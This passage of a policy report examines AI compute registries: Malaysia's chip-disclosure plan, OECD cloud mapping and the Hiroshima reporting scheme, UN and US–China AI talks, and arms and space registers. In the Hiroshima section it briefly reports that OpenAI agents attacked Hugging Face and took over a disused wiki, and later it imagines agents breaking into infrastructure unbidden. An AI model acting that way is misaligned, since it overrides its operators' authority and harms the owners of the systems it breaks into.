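In Malaysia, Johari said on 12 November 2026 that the government would require data centres by law to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The government also wants to know each site's location and operator, and which large cloud companies are behind it. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), 55 of the 117 data-centre projects that Malaysia had approved were operating. Johari said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and then sent them abroad.

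Later in November, Johari narrowed the plan, saying that data centres would only have to declare chips that fall under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Malaysia's declared total could then fall if the United States removed a chip from its control list, even if no chips left Malaysia.

The government expected to bring a bill to Parliament in 2027, so the reporting form, the penalties and the secrecy rules are still undecided. Johari said that US authorities could ask Malaysia to confirm facts about particular sites. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that he did not say whether operators would have to report chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites. As the 100-megawatt example showed, the power figures would be of limited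 use without the chip model.

Operators may also be unable to answer some of the questions. Many Malaysian data centres are colocation sites, which provide the building, power and cooling for other companies' machines. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told reporters that such operators may not know who the end users are, and that most operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. He recommended setting up a secure reporting channel first. If Malaysia does this well, a registry could copy the design, since every country that hosts foreign-owned clusters will face the same problem.

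### The OECD's map of cloud compute

The OECD measures AI compute in public clouds using what cloud companies already publish about their services, so it doesn't need anyone to agree to report. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. Researchers list the regions where each large cloud company operates, look up which AI chips customers can rent there, and add up the results by country.

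The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* reports on a 2023 pilot study that found 187 cloud regions belonging to six companies in 39 economies, with 101 of the regions in OECD countries. Thirteen OECD countries had cloud chips suitable for training advanced models, four more had chips suitable only for running them, and the other 21 had no public cloud compute for AI. The study was the first systematic map of its kind, but it is now several years old.

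Since then the OECD has automated the work. Software queries the public interfaces of seven companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba) and records the chips on offer in each "availability zone", which is smaller than a region but may still contain several data centres. Each zone gets the rating of its best chip. The top rating means the chip can train, adapt and run models.

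This makes the data collection easy to repeat and hard for a government to block. The data also covers three Chinese cloud companies, which the American and European rules cover only in special cases. But the ratings don't measure quantity. A zone with a handful of A100s, a chip from 2020, gets the same rating as a zone with 100,000 B300s. The method also leaves out government facilities and private clusters where a company trains its own models, such as xAI's Colossus, so it misses many of the clusters that would matter most to a registry.

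The OECD hopes to add estimates of energy use and data-centre capacity. Its Expert Group on AI Compute helps governments measure the compute they have, according to the OECD's *AI Compute* page. The group could be a convenient forum for agreeing on common units, although China is not an OECD member.

### How the records would fit together

Suppose an American company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 20,000 newly imported H100s at its own site in Malaysia and sells the model in Europe. The European Commission would know about the model and could ask for its FLOP, but might not know about the site. BIS would have a report of the chip shipment but not of the model. Malaysia would know about the site once its law was in force. The Californian, New York and Korean laws would not apply because training used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the OECD's data would not include the cluster because it is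 private. If a Chinese company trained the same model on its own chips in China and sold it only there, none of these records would include it.

Even for the American company, someone would have to work out that the three files describe the same machines. Governments could make this easier by asking for the same company identifier on all their forms, such as the 20-character Legal Entity Identifier that banks already use. This would cost little, and each government could do it without yet agreeing to share any data.

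| Source | What it covers | Who reports to whom | Who can see the data | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers to the European Commission | Public list of models; trade secrets stay confidential | Cluster locations; models not sold in the EU; military models |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked in January 2025) | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP; clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Developers and cluster owners to the US Department of Commerce | US government | No longer in force |
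| California and New York laws | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers to the public and state offices | Model reports are public; California keeps incident reports confidential | Amount of compute; clusters |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Models from 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers to the Ministry of Science and ICT | The ministry | Clusters; smaller models |
| US remote-access rule | More than 12 million TPP for companies from China and other listed countries | Chip sellers and data centres to BIS | US government | Sites in the United States; other customers |
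| US monthly reports | Advanced chips sent to US-owned buyers in five countries | Chip sellers to BIS | US government | Serial numbers; later movements |
| Malaysia's plan | Chips under US export controls; power use | Data centres to the Malaysian government | Undecided | Other chips; possibly the final users |
| OECD cloud data | Types of chip for rent in each zone | Nobody; the OECD reads public data | Public | Number of chips; private and government clusters |

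## What have the existing international AI bodies changed?

No international body collects data on AI clusters. Several share other information about AI, but none of these can compel its members to do anything. They hold meetings and publish documents, but it is harder to show that they have changed any government's or company's decisions.

The closest thing to a working registry is a scheme that the OECD runs for the G7 group of rich democracies. Companies answer questions about how they manage the risks of their AI systems, and the OECD publishes the answers. The scheme is a registry of safety practices with a weak secretariat, and it has produced two rounds of reports so far.

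### How the OECD scheme works

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023. By the end of the year it had agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code's 11 actions include identifying risks, reporting publicly and helping users recognise AI-made content. In March 2024, G7 ministers promised to monitor how organisations applied the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and opened the monitoring scheme in February 2025.

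The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven parts, covering risk assessment, risk management and security, public reporting on AI systems, governance and incidents, the labelling of AI content, safety research, and benefits to society. Participation is voluntary, but an organisation that takes part must answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again each year.

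Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, secretariat staff check that an organisation submitting a report is in an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions and that its links work. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD then publishes the answers in full and adds the organisation to a list of participants. It states that listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate that the organisation follows the code.

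The OECD's only sanction is to remove an organisation from that list, which it may do if the organisation has not reported for over a year, ignores a request for more information, gives false information or acts against its own report. But OECD staff do not check the substance of reports, so they will learn of a false answer only if an outsider points it out. A compute registry with the same rules could send back a form that left out the type of chip, but it would have to publish a declaration of 40,000 chips even if the site obviously held 100,000.

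The results also depend on who is eligible to report. An organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments that now works jointly with the OECD), or that has signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China appears to be in none of these groups, so its developers cannot report. The rule also excludes organisations from 13 of the 57 countries in the Hiroshima process's "Friends Group" of supporters. These include Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, which all host or plan large data centres.

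### Who has reported

The OECD published the first 19 reports in the spring of 2025. The total was 24 by late November, and one more followed in December. The first round included reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, several Japanese telephone companies and a preparatory school in South Korea.

In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler second version of the questionnaire in Paris. OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete it, and encouraged them to do so by 1 September. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, the OECD received 31 reports between June and September, so at most 31 met the deadline. Four more followed in November. The OECD has since set 15 January 2027 as the cut-off for its next analysis.

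By 30 November 2026, only about 21 of the 56 or so organisations that had pledged to use the new version had a report on the OECD's public list. Mistral, the best-known French developer, had pledged but not reported. Amazon had also pledged, but its only report dated from October 2025. Meta and xAI had neither pledged nor reported. Meta and Mistral knew of the scheme, since both had helped to design the original questionnaire.

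Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, 16 did so again in 2026. By the end of November, the other nine, including Amazon and the Japanese company SoftBank, had gone more than a year without a new report. Under the OECD's rules they could lose their status as participants, though their old reports were still online.

Companies may be more likely to report when their own government hosts the process. Japan, where the process began, supplied nine of the first 24 reports. No French organisation reported in 2025, but nine of the 31 reports published in October 2026 were French, after France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of the new version. The most likely explanation is that host governments encourage companies at home to take part, which a secretariat in Paris would find hard to do in twenty countries. An international compute registry would probably also depend on its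 member governments to bring companies in.

### What two studies found in the reports

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) draws on the first 24 reports, 110 survey answers and interviews with people who had designed, used or followed the scheme. The survey respondents came through LinkedIn, mailing lists and chat groups, so they do not represent the industry as a whole. The Brookings Institution, the Washington think tank that published the study, receives money from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the researchers has since moved to Amazon.

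The study found that writing a report helped companies settle who was responsible for what, find gaps and bring scattered policies together. Reports could also help business customers choose a supplier. However, about half of the respondents had heard of the scheme but did not know it in detail, which limits how many customers could be using reports this way.

The reports were hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages; Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic's at 10 and Microsoft's at 60. Thirteen organisations described company-wide policies, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about models. Someone comparing two developers' safety tests might therefore find a general policy in one report and a description of actual tests in the other.

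They were even harder to verify. Most organisations did not separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do. Many described red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but few gave results such as error rates. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, which a company can change after it has reported. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller firms.

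Bogen and colleagues attribute part of this to the questions. Many covered only whether an organisation did something, not how, so a company could truthfully answer that it had a privacy policy and give no further detail. A compute registry would have an advantage because a question like "How many H100s are at this site?" has a numerical answer. It would have the same trouble with vaguer questions, such as what a cluster is for.

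A second study explains why the OECD might hesitate to demand more. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 participants, most of whom had written their company's report. Some had mainly rearranged material that was already public. Others had to collect new information from colleagues, and several Japanese companies found it difficult to explain the exercise to other departments. The companies that had to collect new information probably learned more from reporting.

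Some of the companies wrote to show international organisations that they followed emerging norms, while others wrote for regulators, business customers, the public or their own employees. Many interviewees were unsure how much detail the OECD wanted.

In June 2025 the researchers presented scoring criteria and a sample ranking to a meeting of participants and officials, some of whom objected strongly. Ema and colleagues concluded that simple scores could discourage companies from volunteering and that audits might work better outside the scheme. They suggested treating a report as a "credit for transparency efforts".

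Companies had reason to object to being compared, but without comparison the scheme loses most of its peer pressure. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company with strong safety practices gains little reputation if outsiders cannot tell it from a weak one, yet companies may resist comparisons that would expose their gaps. A compute registry could not avoid this problem by declining to publish scores, because anyone can sort a list of chip totals. To avoid being ranked, participants would have to keep their totals secret or stay out of the registry.

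### Has the scheme changed what companies do?

The scheme's clearest effect is that companies publish reports they would not otherwise have written in that form. Some also improved their internal coordination. But evidence is missing that any company changed how it tests, secures or releases a model. Bogen and colleagues asked participants whether reporting had encouraged changes to internal policies, with the options "yes", "maybe" and "no". They give no count of the answers and name no company that changed a safety practice.

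Binding law may explain some of what the reports contain. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, notes that the first reports emphasised European Union legislation as an influence on companies' governance of AI. To that extent, companies were describing steps they would have had to take anyway. Downs and colleagues raised the same problem about treaties, where high compliance may mean only that the rules require little.

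OpenAI had reported to the OECD since April 2025, and the OECD's questionnaire covers how organisations manage incidents. But the company began publishing regular reports on unexpected behaviour by its models only in September 2026, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). By then its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Reuters had revealed another incident, the takeover of a disused German wiki, which OpenAI officials had known about and decided not to disclose. The incidents and the press coverage are a much more plausible cause of the new policy than the questionnaire.

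The second version of the questionnaire could make effects easier to detect because several questions now combine tick-boxes with written explanations, which lets the OECD count practices. OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* records that participants in the first round had asked for structured answers and clearer guidance. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) finds that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Twenty of the 26 report specific ways of identifying the risks, and eight assess the tools and data an agent can reach as well as the model itself.

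If that number rose from eight to sixteen next year, the OECD would still have to separate the effect of the scheme from the effects of new laws and accidents. It would also be relying on the companies' own answers, and although tick-box answers are easier to count than written ones, they are no easier to verify.

### What the other bodies may do

In November 2026, AI100, a long-running study of AI hosted by Stanford University, found that international consultations since the first AI safety summit in 2023 had brought no progress, according to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*, which draws on a Japanese newspaper. The study described the resulting declarations as having no legal force or effect on norms, and criticized the United States and China for treating AI as a contest they must win.

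Few of the existing bodies have the powers of even the OECD scheme. The table compares them.

| Body | Members | Powers | Staff | Output | Decision traced to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD reporting scheme | Organisations that volunteer | Receive and publish reports; check that they are complete | OECD secretariat | Company reports and summaries | Companies' decisions to publish reports |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Assess research | Support from the UN Secretariat | Annual report | None found |
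| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Discuss | Support from the UN Secretariat | Annual meeting | None found |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories | Promote cooperation | Headquarters planned in Shanghai | Founding agreement | None found |
| Network of national AI institutes | Ten founding members | Compare methods; run joint tests | Staff of the national institutes | Joint tests and shared methods | None found for the network itself |
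| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Two governments | Exchange views; report incidents | Officials of the two governments | Joint commitments | None found |

### The UN panel and American opposition

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. Its task is to summarise research for governments without telling them what to do. The Dialogue gives governments and others a place to discuss the findings, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The mandate excludes military uses of AI.

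The panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which influenced negotiations although it could not order anyone to cut emissions. An AI panel could help in a similar way, for example by publishing an agreed estimate of the world's AI compute and its rate of growth. Governments could then argue about policy from the same figures. No government or company is known to have changed a decision because of the panel, but its members took their seats in 2026 and have had little time to persuade anyone.

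The United States also opposes the panel. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United States had already declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, as had the United Kingdom. That September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that his government rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

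The vote shows that a large majority can achieve little on this subject. A registry with 117 members but not the United States would lack reports from the country with the most AI compute, unless American companies reported voluntarily. The panel can read American research without American permission, but a registry needs figures that only the companies and their government hold.

American opposition has been narrower in practice than in speeches. Six of the 31 company reports that the OECD published in October 2026 came from the United States. The country is also a founding member of the network of national institutes and has agreed to talks with China. These arrangements all leave American companies and officials free to decide what they hand over. The American government might accept a registry of national totals on the same terms, but it would probably object to any office that looked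 like a first step towards limits.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and China offered the city as its headquarters. By July 2026 the organisation had 29 signatories. China says it is meant to coordinate AI rules and help developing countries share in the technology, which is a wider purpose than a reporting office would have.

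This organisation has led twenty-nine governments to sign, but a signature is weak evidence of what a government will do with its AI programme. No change in a signatory's policy or a company's conduct can yet be traced to the organisation, though five months is too short to call that a failure.

It could be useful to a compute registry because China founded it. China is outside the OECD scheme and is unlikely to trust American export-control records, but it might report chips or clusters more willingly to an office in Shanghai. The United States, however, would have the same doubts about that office as China has about American records. If each power reported only to a body it trusted, neither would learn much about the other unless the two bodies exchanged their data. Using the same definitions and forms from the start would at least keep such an exchange possible.

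### The network of national institutes

Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced AI models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was formed in 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety", which the British and American institutes had already removed from their own names. The United Kingdom coordinates the network, which has no power over its members or over AI companies.

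The network's main practical work is joint testing. Institutes run similar tests on the same models, sometimes in different languages, and compare the results. A small difference in how two institutes set up a test can make the same model look safer in one country than in another. The network therefore helps its members test safety in a consistent way, as a secretariat would help them measure clusters in a consistent way.

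Companies have changed products because of individual institutes. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the American institute had found security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. The British institute had also reported weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI made changes in response to some of them. Neither institute could order a fix, but both had the company's permission to test its systems, the skill to find flaws and a private way to report them.

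OpenAI was working directly with two national institutes, so the international network does not deserve the credit for this. The case is still the best evidence that an AI body without binding powers can change a company's conduct. But the conditions were favourable, because OpenAI wanted to know about the flaws and lost little by fixing them. By contrast, if a secretariat told a government about a missing cluster, the government would often already know about it and prefer to keep it hidden.

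### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the summit.

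The White House then announced that the leaders had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they had also agreed on a regular dialogue, which would meet by November. China's foreign ministry described the outcome in similar terms but used the name China–US AI Dialogue. The White House prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and said that both leaders had accepted it.

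An incident channel could help in a case like the Hugging Face attack. If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure without anyone's orders, Washington would want a quick way to tell Beijing that it was an accident. But Beijing would also need a reason to believe the message, and the channel alone would not provide one. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, who asked whether the agreement defined an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel. Without a definition, it would be unclear whether a stolen model, an automated break-in or a market crash counted.

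On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out American plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, keep humans in control and create a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), he did not say whether the channel from September was working.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what these would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply.

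Bessent was more specific about military uses. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he told an interviewer that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second wording is much looser, because an AI system could choose targets for hours after a human had approved the start of an operation without breaking the promise.

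The promise also has a precedent in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Extending that principle to other military operations would be progress, but neither government has announced a way to check that the other is following it. The agreement may also describe what both armed forces already intended to do, and so have changed nothing.

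The competition over chips continued throughout. On 16 November, two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen, the US government tightened its chip controls again. The remote-access rule described above took effect on the day the leaders met. China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate, while Bessent said the two countries' competition in AI would not affect the military agreement. No export restriction, training run or military programme is known to have changed because of the dialogue.

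The talks could still be useful if they continue. Officials who meet regularly learn whom to call and which explanations the other side will accept, and Kelly and colleagues argue for building this habit before a crisis. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who said that Trump's belief in an American lead gives him more freedom to approve discussions. Chan also considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. A registry would require less than such a treaty, but the subjects Bessent listed did not include reporting chips or clusters.

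## What have voluntary registers of arms, missiles, space objects and biological research achieved?

Governments already send reports on arms sales, biological research, missile launches and satellites to four international registers. None of the offices that run them can visit a site to check a report, or punish a government that sends nothing. Three of the four receive more reports than they used to, but there is little evidence that the reports have changed what governments do.

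| Register | What governments report | Legal duty? | Who runs it | Latest participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Register of Conventional Arms | Last year's exports and imports of heavy weapons | No | The UN's disarmament office | 37 per cent of UN members |
| Reports under the Biological Weapons Convention | Laboratories, disease outbreaks, vaccine plants, past weapons programmes | Members disagree | A support unit of four people | 113 reports in 2024, from about 60 per cent of members |
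| Hague Code of Conduct | Missile and space-rocket programmes each year, and each launch in advance | No | Austria, through a website | 145 subscribing states |
| UN register of space objects | Owner, launch, orbit and general purpose of each object | Yes, for members of a 1975 treaty | The UN's space office | About 88 per cent of spacecraft |

### What the reports contain

The UN General Assembly created the arms register in December 1991, after Iraq invaded Kuwait with an army built up through years of weapons imports. Supporters hoped that published figures would reveal the next dangerous build-up early. Each year by 31 May, governments report the tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other heavy weapons they exported or imported in the previous year, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, publishes the reports in a public database. Reporting the weapons a country already holds, or buys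 from its own factories, is optional, so a country that makes its own tanks can expand its army without appearing in the register.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange annual reports to build confidence in one another. The reports cover high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine factories and any past weapons programme. Members send them to the convention's Implementation Support Unit, created in 2006, which passes them to the other members. The unit's *CBM Report Submissions* page gives the public access only to reports that the submitting government has agreed to make public.

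The Hague Code of Conduct, adopted in 2002, covers ballistic missiles and the rockets that launch satellites, because the two are technically very similar. Subscribing states send an annual declaration and announce each launch in advance. According to the Arms Control Association, a launch notice gives the general class of missile, the time window, the launch area and the planned direction. Subscribers share the declarations and notices on a website that only they can read.

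*The HCoC* (Maitre and Héau, 2020) explains why the commitments in the Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles are so limited. Major powers rely on these missiles for nuclear deterrence, so a ban was impossible, and states with missiles would have opposed a binding text. The drafters left out cruise missiles because armies use them regularly in battle and many governments would have refused to share information about them.

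The space register is the only one of the four that rests on a clear legal duty. Members of the 1975 Registration Convention must tell the UN who launched an object, when and where, basic details of its orbit, and its general function. They must do this "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) in Vienna then publishes the information, according to its *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*.

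### How the talks on a biological weapons protocol collapsed

The biological weapons reports might have become part of a stronger system. In 1994 the convention's members set up a negotiating group, open to all of them, to write a binding protocol on verification. By March 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under it, governments would have had to declare their most relevant laboratories and production plants. A new international organisation would have visited some of them, and members could have asked it to investigate a suspected breach.

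On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft protocol and that redrafting would not make it acceptable. Washington argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, since a weapons laboratory can be small and use the same equipment as a vaccine laboratory. It also said that visits would expose the secrets of American biodefence programmes and drug companies. Some developing countries also objected, mostly because they wanted the protocol to loosen Western export controls on biological equipment.

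Some delegates wanted to continue, but the group worked by consensus and could not proceed without the United States. Six weeks later, press reports revealed secret American biodefence projects, and officials told reporters that the need to keep such work secret had been a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. In December, on the last day of a review conference, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate. The conference adjourned for a year. When it resumed, members agreed only to hold annual meetings on selected topics.

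This left the annual reports as the main way for members to show that they were keeping the convention. According to UNIDIR (2026), members have since set up a working group to develop measures that may include legally binding ones, and a review conference must consider the results no later than 2027. The need for consensus still hinders them. A dispute over a procedural objection from Russia reduced the annual meeting at the end of 2025 to formalities, although none of the dozen or so delegations that spoke about it explicitly supported Russia.

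The American case against the protocol resembles Daley's argument about AI data centres, that checks close enough to catch a breach would also reveal secrets. A stronger proposal for compute would not obviously do better. The United States had less to lose from inspections in 2001 than it would now, because AI chips are central to its rivalry with China.

### Who reports and who stays away

Participation in the arms register has fallen. UNODA's *National Reports on Small Arms Exports* (2023) counts 173 states that have reported at least once since the register began, and in the early 2000s more than a hundred reported in a typical year. According to United Nations (2024), 37 per cent of members, or about 71 states, reported. Governments in the Middle East, one of the largest markets for imported weapons, have rarely taken part.

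China stopped reporting to the UN Register of Conventional Arms in the late 1990s because the United States had listed its arms sales to Taiwan, and did not resume until 2007. China could object in the same way to a compute registry that listed TSMC's factories, so the registry's members would need to agree on how to list Taiwan before asking China for any figures.

The number of biological weapons reports, by contrast, has risen. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization 2025* (2025) gives 17 reports in 1987, 105 in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024. Growth was very slow at first. *BWC confidence building measures* notes that in every year before 2021, fewer than half of the members reported. It links the low numbers to disagreement over the phrase "politically binding", which some members read as requiring reports and others as only encouraging them.

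The missile code began with 93 subscribers and now has 145. *The HCoC at Twenty* (Maitre and Meyzonnade, 2022) reports that only about a third of subscribers sent an annual declaration in 2005, but more than two-thirds did a few years later. The increase came largely from a one-page "nil form" for states with no missiles, and from a better website. China, Iran, Pakistan and North Korea have never subscribed. Brockmann's *Arms control, non-proliferation and use of missiles* counts 42 of 53 African states as subscribers in 2023, but only three of 15 in the Middle East, where missiles are a much more pressing issue.

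The two countries with the largest arsenals were slow to keep the code's main promise, to give notice of launches. The United States sent annual declarations but at first no launch notices, because it was waiting for a joint warning centre with Russia that never opened. Russia had sent notices since 2004 but stopped in January 2008. Arms Control Today's *Russia Halts Missile Launch Notices* reports that Russia stopped because other subscribers had rejected its proposal to make reporting more optional and some of them were not sending notices themselves.

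Maitre and Meyzonnade write that launch notices have since become general practice, and they call the record of states with missiles or space rockets "perfectly satisfactory". However, they publish no yearly counts, and the French foundation behind their paper receives European Union money to support the code.

The space register has the highest coverage, although its percentages count objects while the others count governments. Between late 1986 and the end of 1996, states registered 94 per cent of the 1,297 objects they launched. By 2023, according to UNOOSA, they had registered 15,550 of the almost 17,000 satellites launched since the start of the space age, or about 92 per cent. In July 2025 the figure for all spacecraft was about 88 per cent. States still registered a record 2,636 satellites in 2025, according to a UNOOSA post reprinted by Gondola. Launches have grown so quickly that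 late paperwork probably explains part of the fall in coverage.

### How accurate are the entries?

The seller and the buyer of a weapon should both report it to the arms register, and readers can compare their entries only when both do. Suppose that sellers who report account for 90 per cent of all deliveries, and that 37 per cent of buyers report. If sellers and buyers report independently of each other, readers can compare entries for about 33 per cent of deliveries. If the sellers' share were also 37 per cent, that figure would fall to 14 per cent.

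Even when both the seller and the buyer report a transfer, their entries often disagree, as analysts have found since the register's first year. If one government reports selling 50 tanks and the other reports buying 44, six tanks may still have been at sea on 31 December, the buyer may have counted tanks when they entered service, or the seller may have made a mistake. The UN publishes both figures and does not investigate the difference.

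Serial numbers would help a compute registry trace such differences, but its staff would also need the authority to ask both governments about them, which the arms register's staff lack.

Most entries in the space register are easy to check, because radars and telescopes can follow satellites. The American military publishes the orbits of most satellites, and amateur astronomers track many of the secret ones. Launches are hard to hide for long, so a missing entry is easy to notice.

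The purpose of a satellite is much harder to establish. The United States has typically described its military satellites with a stock phrase about practical uses of space technology "such as weather or communications". Russia usually says its own carry out tasks for the Ministry of Defence. Both descriptions meet the treaty's requirement to give a "general function", but a reader cannot learn from either whether the satellite takes photographs, intercepts radio signals or approaches other satellites.

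Missile launches are visible too, at least to the few countries with early-warning satellites. But the code has no procedure for checking a notice, and its scope is so unclear that two governments could launch the same rocket and disagree in good faith about whether it needed one. nonproliferation.eu's *The HCoC and New Technologies* suggests that subscribers define that scope better, particularly for flights that do not reach orbit and for missiles that fly only partly on a ballistic path.

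The biological reports are the least examined. *BWC confidence building measures* finds that nobody under the convention has the job of compiling or summarising them, and that it is unclear how much governments use them. A member that wants to know whether another country's laboratories have changed must read several years of forms itself, sometimes in a foreign language. The reports' accuracy is unknown because nobody is assigned to check it.

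### Has a report ever exposed a breach or calmed a dispute?

When the Soviet Union sent its first annual report under the Biological Weapons Convention in 1987, it was committing the worst known breach of that convention by running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned how large the programme was in 1989 from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed, and Russia then declared a past weapons programme in its annual report.

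The forms could not have revealed the Soviet programme earlier, because its managers could decide what went into them. False reports may still have some value, since other governments can compare them with what a defector says, but in this case the defector mattered far more than the reports. This supports giving a compute registry a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

Launch notices have the more modest purpose of stopping a government from mistaking a test for an attack. UNODA (2026) told the code's annual meeting that notices reduce the risk of misinterpretation. This is plausible but hard to prove, because a misinterpretation that was prevented leaves no record.

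Advance notice of a launch can fail to prevent a false alarm. In the best-known case, on 25 January 1995, Russian forces went on alert after Norway launched a research rocket from its Andøya test site. The Norwegian foreign ministry had sent a letter about the launches beforehand. According to some accounts, the letter got lost in the Russian bureaucracy. Officials may instead have registered it without noticing that this rocket was much bigger than the more than 600 previously launched from the same site. If so, officials in Moscow had the correct information, but the radar operators did not have it in a useful form.

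China, which sends no notices through the code, fired a missile from a submarine into the Pacific in July 2026. nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) describes what followed. Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed that China had warned them, but still expressed concern. The US State Department complained that the warning had come only a few hours ahead and contained few details. In August the United States and forty other countries issued a statement calling for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches. China's ambassador called the statement political and said that neither the code nor China's own past notices bound it to anything.

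China's notice may have kept anyone from treating the missile as an attack, but it did not stop the argument about the test. Announcing a large training run would probably have the same limits. It could keep the run from surprising a rival but leave the rival just as worried about the model.

The clearest use of a register in a dispute involved a satellite. In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 fell on northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris from its nuclear reactor. Canada's claim for compensation cited the launch notice that the Soviet Union had sent to the UN two months earlier. The Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars. The notice put ownership beyond dispute, but it probably did not decide the matter, since the Soviet Union did not deny that the satellite was its own. The treaty did not require governments to disclose that a satellite carried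 a reactor, which was the information Canada most needed.

There is no comparable case for the arms register. No one can show that the missile code has reduced the number of missiles either. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute on peace and arms, reports that at least 27 states had ballistic missiles in 2022, compared with 34 in 2002, but the number of types in service rose significantly over that period. Maitre and Meyzonnade, who strongly support the code, concede that its contribution is hard to evaluate.

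### What went with high and low reporting

Simple forms helped increase reporting. States with nothing to declare can report in a few minutes by using the missile code's nil form or ticking boxes on the biological reports. But many of the extra reports came from states with little or nothing to disclose, so the number of reports rose more than the amount of useful information did.

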